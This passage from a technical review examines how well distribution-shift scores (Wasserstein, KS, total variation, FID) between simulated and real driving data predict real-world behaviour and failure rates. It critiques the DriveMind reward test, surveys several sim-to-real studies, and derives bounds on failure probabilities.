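Wasif and colleagues call the W1 of 0.028 and the KS of 0.105 low but don't say what value would have been high. They take this to confirm that the reward works on real scenes without further training, and their abstract mentions "potential for real-world deployment".

DriveMind is more cautious in its limitations section, which warns that sensor noise, hidden objects and segmentation errors can corrupt the reward. The paper also acknowledges that its tests used only CARLA and still dash-cam images, and that closed-loop tests with a real vehicle are still necessary.

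### A near-doubling of negative rewards

The following calculations are not in the paper and use only its rounded figures. At a reward of zero, the CDF is 0.120 for the simulated images and 0.226 for the real ones, a gap of 0.106. The reported KS, which is the largest gap between the two CDFs, is 0.105, so within rounding the largest gap is at zero. The KS therefore reflects the near-doubling in the share of negative rewards. Of the 10,000 real images, 2,260 were closer to the hazard phrase than to the ideal one, compared with the 1,200 expected at the rate in the simulated Town 2.

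The appendix describes separate comparisons for the two cosines, but the results give only one W1 and one KS. The agreement at zero suggests that at least the KS was computed on the combined reward.

This change is hard to see in the means and standard deviations. Two bell curves with the reported values would have about 5% and 8% of their rewards below zero, instead of 12% and 22.6%. But the negative rewards on real images can't be very low on average, because an average below about −0.04 would require a standard deviation above 0.085. Many of these images are therefore only a little closer to the hazard phrase, and the difference between rewards of −0.02 and 0.02 may mean very little.

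A W1 of 0.028 looks tiny for a reward that could in principle run from −1 to 1. But the actual rewards occupy only a small part of that range, and 0.028 is 0.35 of the simulated standard deviation. It is also more than twice the drop in the mean, which is 0.012. If the CDFs did not cross, W1 would equal that drop, so they must cross. Some of the simulated rewards have to move down to match the real distribution, and others have to move up. Averaged over all frames, the two movements satisfy

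down + up = 0.028

down − up = 0.012

which gives 0.020 down and 0.008 up. The mean shows only the difference between them.

The curves also differ over a wide range of rewards. The gap is never more than 0.105, so an area of 0.028 between them requires a width of at least 0.028/0.105, or about 0.27. That is more than three standard deviations of the simulated rewards, so the change extends well beyond the images with rewards near zero. The paper doesn't include a histogram, which would show where the rest of the change lies.

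### Whether chance could explain it

With 10,000 independent frames in each sample, the 5% critical value for the KS statistic is about 0.019, and the observed value is more than five times as large. If the real images are the labelled frames, each comes from a different video, so they should be nearly independent. Some of the videos come from the same ride, which may make the effective sample size somewhat smaller.

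The simulated side is harder to judge because Wasif and colleagues do not state how many frames they used. Against 10,000 independent real images, a KS of 0.105 would be non-significant only if the simulated frames were equivalent to fewer than about 170 independent ones. If correlations last about five seconds, as in the earlier example of a drive recorded at ten frames a second, 170 independent frames correspond to about 28 minutes of driving. An episode in Town 2 lasts about 6.4 minutes at the reported speed and distance, so the result would be non-significant only if the sample came from four episodes or fewer.

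Such a small sample would not help the argument for close alignment, because the data would then be compatible with a true KS as high as about 0.21. The appendix mentions averages and standard deviations over three separate subsets of the real images, but the results don't include the standard deviations, which would have given some idea of how much the real data vary.

### The policy's actions play no part

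The policy takes a control step on every real image, but the reward depends only on the image and the two phrases, not on the policy's action. A policy that pressed the accelerator to the floor in every frame would have received the same rewards on the real images. The fourth reward term does depend on the action, but Wasif and colleagues don't report its values on real images or the actions the policy took.

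Those actions would have been hard to interpret anyway. According to the appendix, the policy had no route to follow, although it had relied on ten route points in training. The steering angle was probably missing too. It normally comes from the vehicle's internal network, and a survey, *Multi-modal Fusion Technology based on Vehicle Information* (2022), lists GPS data for BDD100K but no data from that network.

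It is also unclear whether the test involves anything the system learned in Town 2. The main text refers to the adaptive reward, whose phrases change with the scene, but the appendix gives formulas with fixed phrases. CLIP did not change during training. If the phrases were also fixed, the test compares CLIP's response to two sets of pictures, and VLM-RL's reward would have given the same result with the same phrases and weights.

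The paper's experiments show how much the driving depends on parts of the reward that the real-image test leaves out. Without the vehicle-state term, the policy drove at only 0.58 km/h and completed no episode successfully. The policy still finished 67% of its episodes without a collision when the term that the test examines was removed.

### What happened to the camera data

The scores compare segmentations of real and simulated images, not the images themselves. A segmentation leaves out glare, darkness, rain and texture, except where they cause mistakes in the segmentation. Whether the comparison includes such mistakes depends on how the outlines were drawn, and the paper gives two different accounts. In the main text, a pretrained network finds the road and the vehicles. In the appendix, each image has ground-truth masks for lanes and vehicles, which normally means that people drew or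 checked the outlines.

If a network drew the outlines, its errors on real photographs could explain some of the 1,060 extra negative rewards. Lighting alone can considerably affect perception. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on daytime images from BDD100K and measured an average precision of 30.6 on other daytime images and 23.6 on images from other times of day.

If the outlines were ground truth, the test leaves out perception error, one of the main sources of the sim-to-real gap. But Yu and colleagues provide pixel-level outlines for only 1,000 of the 10,000 validation images. For the other 9,000, someone would have had to make the vehicle masks from rectangular boxes.

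The segmentations of the real images may leave out pedestrians. Both accounts of them mention only vehicles and the road or its lanes, whereas the simulated segmentations also include pedestrians and obstacles. If the real ones leave out pedestrians, a frame with a child in the road gets the same reward as an otherwise identical frame without the child.

The conversion to a bird's-eye view can introduce errors. BDD100K has no lidar, so the program must estimate distances from a single camera, whose position varies from car to car. A simple conversion assumes a flat road and a known camera angle. For a camera 1.3 m above the road, a 1° error in tilt would place a car 30 m away at about 21 m or 50 m, depending on the direction of the error. Wasif and colleagues do not say how they handled this for the dash-cam images.

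### Different streets as well as different pictures

The two sets of segmentations would differ even if they were perfect, because they show different streets. Town 2 has single-lane roads and at most 40 other vehicles, while BDD100K includes motorways and streets in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seen from above, a six-lane motorway looks unlike anything in Town 2, however accurate the simulator is. The traffic may not match either. The appendix labels every real scene "empty", which in CARLA means no other vehicles, but it also says that the real images come with vehicle masks.

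W1 and KS therefore reflect both the different streets and any effect of moving from simulation to reality. The two effects could add up or partly cancel. If unfamiliar road layouts lowered the reward and missing pedestrians raised it, the total distance could be smaller than either effect alone.

Comparing two simulated towns would help separate the effect of different streets from the sim-to-real gap. Town 2 and Town 4 are both simulated, so a difference in their rewards can't come from that gap. CARLA's catalogue describes Town 4 as a small mountain town with a figure-of-eight motorway. If W1 between the two towns' rewards were also around 0.03, different streets alone could produce a distance as large as the one reported. That explanation would be less likely if W1 were 0.003. Wasif and colleagues name Town 4 as one of their test towns but don't report this comparison.

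They also give no real-data baseline, such as the W1 between rewards on BDD100K images from New York and from the Bay Area.

### What the result does support

The test shows that the reward calculation runs on segmentations of real dash-cam scenes and returns values on roughly the same scale as in simulation. The mean fell by 9%, the spread hardly changed, and more than three quarters of the rewards remained positive. This is useful for developers who want to continue training on real recordings or use the reward to find scenes worth reviewing in them. If the rewards had been ten times smaller, or nearly the same for every image, they would first have had to recalibrate or replace this term.

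For either use, low rewards also have to correspond to dangerous scenes, and comparing distributions cannot test that. Randomly shuffling the 10,000 real rewards among the images would leave W1 and KS unchanged, even if an image from just before a crash ended up with the highest reward. The reported figures give some reason to doubt that low rewards correspond to danger, since more than a fifth of the real images were closer to the hazard phrase and presumably very few of those drivers were about to crash.

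A direct test of whether the reward detects danger on real roads would need labelled frames. People could select several hundred real frames from the seconds before known crashes and pair each with an uneventful frame from a similar street. The test would measure how often the dangerous frame gets the lower reward. If the reward were unrelated to danger, this would happen in about half of the pairs.

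## Whether small shift scores go with the same driving behaviour

A small shift score supports a safety argument only if the driving software behaves the same way in simulation as on the road. DriveMind's test could not check this because it measured no driving on real roads, and such checks are uncommon in the research as a whole. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 peer-reviewed studies of the sim-to-real gap in driving tests from 4,195 publications. They classified 56 as only measuring the gap, 103 as only trying to reduce it, and 76 as doing both.

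They also sorted most of the metrics in these studies into four families.

| Family of metrics | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | Detection rate, average precision, FID | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Speed, path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration, steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collision rate, time to collision | 34 |

Only 61 studies report metrics from two or more families, nine from three or more and three from all four. These counts imply that 140 studies used exactly one family and 34 used none.

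The figure of 61 is only a rough guide to how many studies tested a link between data and driving. It leaves out some studies that tested part of this link, because the first family contains both image scores such as FID and detection results. It may also include studies that reported two kinds of metric without relating them. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell from their records how many studies traced a difference in the sensor data through the software's behaviour to the test verdict. Of the 235 studies, 89 tested no driving software, often because the simulator itself was the subject. The mapping covers only English-language work since 2018 from one database, so it misses companies' internal work.

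### A traffic-signal controller in changed traffic

Few experiments vary a shift score in many steps and measure performance at each step. Tonguz and Taschin (2025) did this in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, but for traffic lights instead of cars. They used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a four-way intersection in Orem, Utah. American traffic engineers divide the movements at such an intersection into eight groups, called phases. Every second, the controller chooses which pair of phases gets a green light. It receives the number of vehicles within 30 m in each phase, the colour of each light and how long ago that light last changed.

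The vehicles came from SUMO, a traffic simulator, which reproduced real hourly counts from the intersection. The controller trained on the traffic between 7 and 8 am on one Tuesday, with 3,978 vehicles. To compare another hour with the training hour, Tonguz and Taschin computed the share of vehicles p(i) in each phase i and took the largest difference:

D = max |p_A(i) − p_B(i)|

They call D the KS distance, but their formula gives the largest gap between two shares, not between two CDFs. A KS statistic would compare running totals of the shares from phase 1 to phase 8, so its value would depend on how engineers happened to number the phases.

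| Hour | D | Share of vehicles that got through | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

Performance falls as D rises, but D is not the only factor. D differs by only 0.002 between the last two rows, while the travel time doubles. The hours also had different numbers of vehicles, and more traffic means longer queues whatever the pattern.

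To separate the two effects, Tonguz and Taschin built artificial hours of traffic. In 11 of these, they changed the shares and kept the total number of vehicles fixed. In another seven, they varied the total from 2,000 to 7,000 and kept the shares fixed. They then combined seven sets of shares with 13 totals between 4,000 and 7,000 to make 91 scenarios. On average, a rise of 0.02 in D increased travel time by 42% and cut the proportion of vehicles that got through by 3.7%. An extra 500 vehicles an hour increased travel time by 76% and cut that proportion by 4.3%.

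The pattern of traffic therefore mattered even when its volume did not change, which is good evidence that D measured something relevant to this controller. But D uses only shares, so it is zero when only the volume changes, and volume also affected the controller's performance. With the shares fixed, the controller did best at about 4,000 vehicles, close to the number it had trained with. It let a smaller proportion of vehicles through in heavier traffic and, more surprisingly, in lighter traffic.

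Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the controller when D reaches 0.04, the point where travel time roughly doubles. This threshold is less reliable than the direction of their result, because the paper uses two different scales for D. The description of the 91 scenarios gives values from 0 to 0.6, but the discussion and an appendix use steps of 0.02 up to 0.12. If the first scale is correct, the threshold is several times too low.

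The steps also changed the traffic in different ways. According to the appendix, the differences in the eight shares add up to 0.12 when D is 0.02, so the shares of at least six phases must have changed. When D is 0.12, the differences add up to about 0.24, the smallest possible total, because a gain of 0.12 in one phase requires equal losses elsewhere. The first step therefore redistributed traffic among most of the phases, while the largest value of D came from a change concentrated in one phase. This may be why performance already dropped sharply at the first step.

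The experiment also lacks a comparison with a controller trained on the changed traffic. Some of the extra travel time may remain even after retraining, because some traffic patterns are harder to serve. If most drivers want to make the same left turn, for example, they will queue under any controller. All the runs simulated a single intersection, so the study compares one simulated traffic pattern with another rather than simulation with reality.

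### Steering on reconstructed images

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) connects image scores to closed-loop driving more directly, through an experiment with a real car. It presents a tool that turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario with the same road and parked cars. The tool can show the driving software either CARLA's own images or images from Gaussian splatting, which renders the scene from the original photographs.

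An end-to-end network steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 m of a residential street in Munich, using images from one front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The same network then drove the simulated street three times with each kind of image. FID and KID (a kernel MMD on features from the same image network that FID uses) measured how far each set of images lay from the recording.

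| | Real street | CARLA images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | – | 245.9 | 37.7 |
| KID | – | 0.246 | 0.012 |
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route covered | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | – | 67.3% |

With CARLA's images, the simulated car left the road twice and crashed once. These were false alarms, since the real car had no trouble on the street. With the reconstructed images, the shift scores fell by 85% and 95%, and the simulated car passed, as the real car had. Three runs on each side are too few for significance at the 5% level, but all three failures came about a fifth of the way along the route, so they were probably not bad luck.

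The network still drove differently in simulation than on the real street. On the reconstructed images, the car was outside the corridor for about two thirds of the recorded positions, by an average of 0.49 m. Its steering was also smoother than on the street, with an average jitter of 0.87 radians per second compared with 1.17. An FID of 37.7 was low enough for the simulated and real tests to give the same result on whether the car finished. If the tests had required the car to stay in the corridor, the network would have failed in simulation and passed on the street.

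The comparison includes only two kinds of image, so it cannot show how low FID has to be. It also doesn't identify which difference caused the failures. CARLA's textures and lighting differed from the real ones, and the tool does not yet rebuild roadside objects. The splatting model was trained on a recording of the same route, an advantage it would not have in a new scenario. The comparison included no moving traffic.

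### When image scores and errors disagree

The results of an older study varied between components. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) examined 13 existing image scores with two components. One was a vehicle detector, which they ran on 1,064 pairs of KITTI photographs and Virtual KITTI copies. The other was a steering network for a 1:16-scale car on an 11 m indoor track, with 197 pairs of images they had matched by hand.

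Lambertenghi and Stocco used two kinds of neural network to restyle the simulated images to look real. They took images from an early, a middle and a late stage of each network's training, which gave six sets of varying quality for each component. For each set, they calculated the correlation between an image's score and the component's error on that image, relative to its error on the matching real image. The table gives the range of the six correlations. A useful distance between images should have a clearly positive correlation with the error.

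| Distance between paired images | Vehicle detector | Steering network |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between pixels | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.07 |
| Mean squared pixel difference | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| Difference in outlines, all classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Difference in outlines, vehicles or road only | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

The Wasserstein distance here compares each image with its partner, rather than comparing two whole collections, and it was almost unrelated to the errors of either component. The pixel difference was somewhat useful for steering but misleading for the detector. In three of the six sets, images closer to the real photograph pixel by pixel led to larger detection errors. Perhaps those images closely matched the road and sky, which fill most of the frame, but blurred the cars.

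The evidence is weaker for scores that compare whole collections of images. Lambertenghi and Stocco found that FID had a correlation of 0.24 with the detector's error and 0.64 with the steering network's, while KID had a correlation of 0.54 with both. They computed these correlations from an average for each set of images. With only six sets, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.64 may be due to chance.

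They designed the scores in the last two rows of the table themselves. They further trained a network that outlines objects in street scenes on the classes that matter for each task, then compared its outlines in the restyled image with the original ones. Counting only vehicles for the detector and only the road for the steering network gave the most consistent results. Even the highest correlation, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error.

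The success of this score is not very surprising, because it measures whether a second network can still find the cars in the restyled image. That makes it closer to a test with a stand-in detector than to a general distance between data sets, which is probably an advantage when choosing between two ways of restyling images. Running the actual detector on the same pairs would support a safety argument more directly.

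These were open-loop tests, and the restyling methods are now dated. Gaussian splatting has since become a common alternative. A team that includes both researchers used it in the Cam2Sim experiment and evaluated the rendered images with FID, KID and two pairwise image scores, but not with the task-specific score.

Lambertenghi and Stocco also measured which parts of each image influenced the component's output. Their best score failed on this measure, because for the detector a larger difference in the outlines went with slightly better placed attention (correlations from −0.08 to −0.24).

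### The same output from different evidence

A network can give the same output on a real image and its simulated copy for different reasons. For example, it might steer by the lane edges in the real image and by a rendering fault in the sky in the copy. The two steering angles may agree on this pair, but if the fault moves in the next scene, only the simulated car will turn.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure how often the evidence behind an output changes. They used three trained networks with fixed weights. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the area where the car can drive and one marks lane lines. Their method has four steps:

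1. A program searches for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by about 0.1.
2. The size of the change at each pixel gives a map of the evidence that decides the output.
3. The program averages this map over a grid of 16 × 16 cells.
4. The evidence distance is the mean squared difference between the map for the real image and the map for its copy.

The real images were 96 photographs from KITTI. Ten image generators, trained with different objectives, each made a copy of every photograph from the outlines in the corresponding Virtual KITTI scene, giving 960 comparisons for each network. Safaei and colleagues computed the rank correlation between output agreement and evidence distance. If matching outputs came from matching evidence, the correlation would be strongly negative.

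| Network | 96 pairs | 95% interval | 60 pairs from two other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 | −0.072 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.051 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 | −0.019 |

All the correlations are weak, and the one for steering in the main test has the opposite sign to the one hoped for. In the last column, which covers scenes that none of the generators had trained on, the correlations are close to zero. Three of the generators produced visibly poor images, but the correlations in the main test stayed weak without them, at 0.29, −0.07 and −0.06.

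An evidence distance that measured nothing would also produce weak correlations, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a case where they knew the answer. They added a small patch to a corner of the image, then retrained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the patch and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The evidence distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch as for the other copy, and the patch-reading copy's map was concentrated on the patch. The distance can therefore detect when a network gives the right output for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the other two networks.

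The maps are still noisy. Safaei and colleagues recomputed the evidence distances for the 60 pairs with a second, simpler method, which uses the output's sensitivity to each pixel. The two methods ranked the comparisons similarly for the drivable-area network, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlations for steering and lane lines were only 0.13 and 0.11. A measurement that depends so much on the method will correlate weakly with almost anything, even if the true relation is strong. The drivable-area result is therefore the most reliable of the three. Its evidence distances were only weakly related to output agreement under both methods (−0.051 with the first and −0.117 with the second).

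The copies were also poor substitutes for the photographs. On a scale where 1 means identical outputs, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Better copies might show a relation that these did not. Misleading copies, which ranked high for appearance and output agreement but had a large evidence distance, made up 14.8% of cases. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if those rankings were unrelated to evidence distance.

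The study's claims cover only still camera images from a few KITTI scenes. It involved no driving and has no data on planning, collisions or other road outcomes. It also did not test whether a large evidence distance on one pair predicts a wrong output on a later pair, which is the main reason to care about the evidence. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend treating a large distance as a reason to inspect or reject a simulated scene, but a small one as removing only one source of doubt.

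### When a score is informative

The traffic-signal score followed performance because it represents the data as the share of vehicles in each phase, which is close to what the controller reacts to. Similarly, comparing only the outlines of vehicles worked better for a vehicle detector than comparing every pixel. A representation tied to the task can still leave out something important, as the signal score left out traffic volume. Before using a score, engineers can list the properties of the data that the component depends on and check that changing each one changes the score.

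A score that works for one component may not work for another that uses the same camera. The pixel difference was partly useful for the steering network and misleading for the detector. Safaei and colleagues found something similar with structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two images look. In the two additional scenes, copies that looked more like the Virtual KITTI images they were meant to reproduce had smaller evidence distances for the drivable-area network (a correlation of −0.41), but not for the other two networks, where the measures were unrelated. Distances between features inside the tested networks also helped little in the main test, with correlations no larger than 0.20.

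Even with one component and a suitable representation, different kinds of shift with the same score can have different effects. In a simplified intersection, each phase can let 600 vehicles through in an hour, and 4,000 vehicles arrive in total. A shift that moves 200 vehicles to one phase, drawn evenly from the others, gives a D of 0.05.

| Phase that gains 200 vehicles | Before | After | Waiting at the end of the hour |
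|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet left turn | 350 | 550 | 0 |
| Busy road straight ahead | 550 | 750 | 150 |

The score is the same in both cases, but only the second leaves a queue. If engineers know that their simulator tends to put too few vehicles on the busy road, a D of 0.05 is a warning. Without that knowledge, the score is compatible with either outcome.

A large shift score can be harmless if the component ignores the difference or corrects for it. For example, setting every lidar brightness value to zero in simulation doesn't affect a detector that never reads those values. A slight yellow tint in every simulated image can also be harmless if the detector corrects for colour first.

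A difference between simulated and real driving data can be harmful even if its shift score is zero. Suppose that the real car's computer delivers each camera frame 0.05 seconds later than the simulator does. The delay changes none of the images, so it does not affect a score that compares the two sets of images. But at 20 m/s, the real car starts to brake 1 m later. If the simulated car stops 0.6 m before a pedestrian crossing, the real one stops 0.4 m into it. If the simulated car stopped 5 m before the crossing, the same delay would not change the test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn in their mapping that a small timing error can flip a verdict near a braking threshold, and they list only two studies that try to model the timing of the vehicle's computer.

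Engineers can calibrate a shift score against a detector's performance by introducing a known fault in small steps, for example by removing 1%, 2% and then 5% of the lidar points on pedestrians. At each step, they compute the score and count how many pedestrians the detector misses. Plotting the misses against the score shows how high the score can go for that fault before the detector misses too many pedestrians. Each fault and each version of the detector needs its own curve. Engineers also need to check the curve on faults and scenes they did not use to draw it, because a score that tracks performance on six sets of images may not do so on a seventh.

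Tonguz and Taschin's 91 scenarios are a calibration of this kind, although every point comes from a simulator. DriveMind's W1 of 0.028 has no such calibration, so we don't know what change in driving it corresponds to. Cam2Sim has real runs for comparison but only two simulated points, one where the car failed and one where it finished.

A curve based on real driving would need many scenarios run both in simulation and on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose public benchmarks of such paired runs. These would report all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and on the road, with separate figures for routine scenarios and for those close to the pass mark. In routine scenarios, even a poor simulator may agree with reality, because the car has metres to spare.

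## What a small distance can prove about failure rates

Few teams have calibrated a shift score against real driving, so it matters how much a small distance proves by itself. Suppose engineers know the distances between the simulated and real distributions exactly, with no sampling error. Let P_sim(A) be the probability of a failure event A in simulation and P_real(A) its probability on the road. How large can P_real(A) be if both P_sim(A) and the distance are small?

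### Total variation and KS

Total variation (TV), the largest difference in probability for any event, gives the strongest guarantee:

P_real(A) ≤ P_sim(A) + TV

If the simulated failure rate is one in a million and TV is 0.01, the real failure rate is at most about 1%. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also describes TV as the share of pairs that still differ when simulated outcomes are matched with real ones to make as many pairs as possible identical. With a TV of 0.01, 99% of the pairs are identical, but every real outcome in the other 1% could be a failure. To guarantee a real failure rate of at most two in a million, TV would have to be one in a million.

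The bound applies only to events that can be determined from the compared data. For example, the total variation distance between two sets of camera images does not limit the probability of a collision, because a collision also depends on what the car does next.

The KS distance limits how much an event's probability can differ between simulated and real data, but only for events defined by thresholds on the measured quantity, such as "the gap to the car ahead is at most 5 m". If this happens once in a million simulated frames and KS is 0.01, it could happen in about 1% of real frames, about 10,000 times as often. For a range of values, such as 5 to 10 m, the probability can differ by up to twice the KS distance, because it is calculated by subtracting one point on the CDF from another, and each point can differ by up to the KS distance.

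KS can be tiny even when the probability of an event made up of many separate ranges differs greatly between simulation and the road. Suppose a simulated sensor returns only even numbers of centimetres up to 100 m, and the real sensor only odd numbers, with all values equally common. KS is 0.0002 and W1 is 1 cm, but TV is 1 because the event "an even number of centimetres" always happens in simulation and never on the road. A neural network trained on the simulated readings could in principle learn to rely on this pattern.

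### From W1 to a failure rate

W1 limits averages. According to the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, if a function h changes by at most L for each unit of the measured quantity, then

|average of h in simulation − average of h on the road| ≤ L × W1

For example, a controller might increase its braking by at most 0.5 m/s² for each metre the gap shrinks. If the W1 distance between the simulated and real gaps is 0.02 m, the controller's average braking differs by at most 0.01 m/s² between simulation and real driving.

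Failure is a yes-or-no outcome, so the function that represents it jumps from 0 to 1 and has no maximum slope. If the simulated car always stops 1 cm before the line at a pedestrian crossing and the real car always stops 1 cm past it, W1 is 2 cm, but the failure rate is 0% in simulation and 100% in reality.

A limit on the failure rate is still possible if simulated runs rarely come close to failing. Let A_r be the failure event enlarged by r, meaning all outcomes within a distance r of a failure. The argument has three steps:

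1. An analyst pairs real outcomes with simulated ones so that the average distance within a pair is W1.
2. At most a share W1/r of the pairs can be more than r apart, because a larger share would push the average above W1. (This is Markov's inequality.)
3. If a real outcome is a failure, either its simulated partner is within r of a failure or the two are more than r apart.

Therefore

P_real(A) ≤ P_sim(A_r) + W1/r

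Gibbs and Su use the same reasoning to relate W1 to the Prokhorov distance, which is defined through enlarged events.

With W1 = 0.02 m and r = 2 m, W1/r is 0.01, so the real car could fail in 1% of runs even if no simulated car comes within 2 m of failing. For example, suppose the simulated car always stops 2 m before the crossing. The real car does the same in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it rolls up to the line, which counts as a failure. W1 is then exactly 0.02 m. Proving a failure rate of at most one in a million with the same r would require a W1 of at most 2 micrometres, far below the noise of any lidar.

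In most tests, the stopping position varies. The table is based on an assumed normal distribution of simulated stopping positions, with a mean of 5 m before the line and a standard deviation of 1 m. Under this distribution, about one simulated run in 3.5 million fails.

| r | Simulated runs that stop less than r before the line | W1/r, with W1 = 0.02 m | Upper limit on real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
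| 1 m | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 m | 0.13% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 m | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The lowest limit in the table is 1.1%, and the true worst case is not much lower. If the 0.87% of runs with the smallest margins ended at the line instead, W1 would be about 0.02 m. A W1 of that size is therefore compatible with a real failure rate about 30,000 times the simulated one.

No general formula turns a small W1 into a small TV. *On the geometry of weak convergence without total variation convergence* (2026) notes that TV is always at least as large as the Prokhorov distance, but that no general inequality holds in the other direction. Adding random noise to the data changes this. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* cites a result by which W1 does limit TV once sufficiently smooth noise has been added to both data sets. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the limit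 is

TV ≤ 0.4 × W1/σ

If W1 is 0.02 m and the noise is 0.1 m, TV is at most 0.08. This limit applies only if the driving software receives the noisy readings, and more noise makes those readings less useful.

Engineers could also compare failure itself, recording each run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. W1 and KS then both equal the difference between the simulated and real failure rates. But measuring that difference requires enough real runs to estimate the real failure rate directly, and developers use simulation largely to avoid those runs.

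### What a representation can hide

These limits apply to the data used to compute the distance. Different sensor readings can have the same features, so TV can shrink when an analyst replaces sensor data with features. It cannot grow, because identical readings always have identical features. W1 can also shrink simply because the features have a smaller scale.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, a representation that maps every input to the same constant. Every measure of distance between the two sets of features is then zero, however different the original data are.

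A representation that keeps some information can have the same problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which one data set fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and the other fills the remaining two quarters. The marginal distributions match, as with speed and gap in the earlier example, so keeping only one coordinate gives a distance of zero, even though the original TV is 1. DriveMind's reward reduces a picture to one number, so even a KS of zero would not have shown that the simulated and real pictures were alike.

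If a detector reads only the compared features, the total variation (TV) distance between those features in simulated and real data limits how much the frequency of each output can change. With a TV of 0.01, a detector that reports a pedestrian in 5% of simulated frames will report one in 4% to 6% of real frames, but this does not limit how many of those reports are wrong.

### Why error rates need real labels

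Zhao and colleagues restate a widely used bound by Ben-David and colleagues on a classifier's error rate in new conditions. Let h be a detector that answers yes or no, and let h* be the classifier with the smallest combined error on simulated and real data. The bound uses two quantities:

- λ is the combined error of h*, its error rate in simulation plus its error rate on the road.
- d is the largest difference between how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree on simulated data and how often they disagree on real data.

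On the road, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The two disagree at most d more often on the road than in simulation. In simulation, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

real error ≤ simulated error + d + λ

(Zhao and colleagues print ½d, which fits Ben-David's original definition of a distance twice as large.)

Engineers can measure the simulated error and estimate d without labels showing what was on the real road, but they need those labels to calculate λ. In the earlier dark-car example, the software made no errors in simulation, and the readings had the same distribution in both settings, so d was 0. If every lidar return means something is there, the best classifier based on those readings still misses 18 cars in 10,000 real looks. So λ is 0.0018 and accounts for all the missed cars.

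Zhao and colleagues also construct a case in which matching the features makes the error on real inputs as large as possible. Simulated inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct output is "yes" above −0.5. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct output is "yes" below 1.5. A classifier that outputs "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both settings, so λ is 0.

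The representation then adds 1 to each simulated input and subtracts 1 from each real one. Both sets are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every distance between them is zero. But "yes" is now correct above 0.5 in simulation and below 0.5 on the road. Every classifier is therefore right in one setting exactly where it is wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add to 1. A detector with no errors in simulation is wrong on every real input. The original data contained enough information to avoid this, but the representation removed it.

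A related problem arises when pedestrians are more common in one setting than in the other. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both, but pedestrians appear in 2% of simulated scenes and 10% of real scenes near a school. A detector that makes no errors in simulation reports a pedestrian in 2% of simulated scenes. It must then also report one in 2% of real scenes, because it receives the same mix of features. It therefore misses the pedestrians in at least 8% of real scenes, or four fifths of the scenes that contain any. In general,

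simulated error + real error ≥ difference in the share of pedestrian scenes − TV between the features

Zhao and colleagues use a different distance to prove a more general lower limit of this kind on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the limit holds whatever algorithm produced the features. The limit rises as the features match more closely.

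Developers often add extra hazards to simulations on purpose. A network trained to make simulated and real images indistinguishable will give a small shift score by design. If hazards occur at different rates in simulation and on the road, a small score means the network must make errors.

### Errors that build up during a drive

In a closed-loop drive, a very small difference at each step can make the bound useless. Suppose that, starting from the same situation, the simulated and real distributions of what happens in the next tenth of a second differ by a TV of 0.0001. At each step, at least 99.99% of paired runs that were identical so far remain identical. Adding the differences over T steps gives a simple bound of T × 0.0001 on the TV between whole drives. Multiplying the shares of runs that remain identical gives a slightly better bound, 1 − 0.9999^T.

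| Length of drive | Steps at 10 per second | Simple bound | Better bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 minute | 600 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 60% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 360% | 97% |

After an hour of driving, the simple bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Even under the better bound, almost every real drive could differ from its simulated counterpart. To limit the additional failure rate to one in a million per hour, the difference at each step would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion.

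A shift score on pooled frames does not measure the per-step distance, which compares what happens next in simulation and in reality from the same situation. The pooled frames could match perfectly even if the simulator gets every response to braking wrong.

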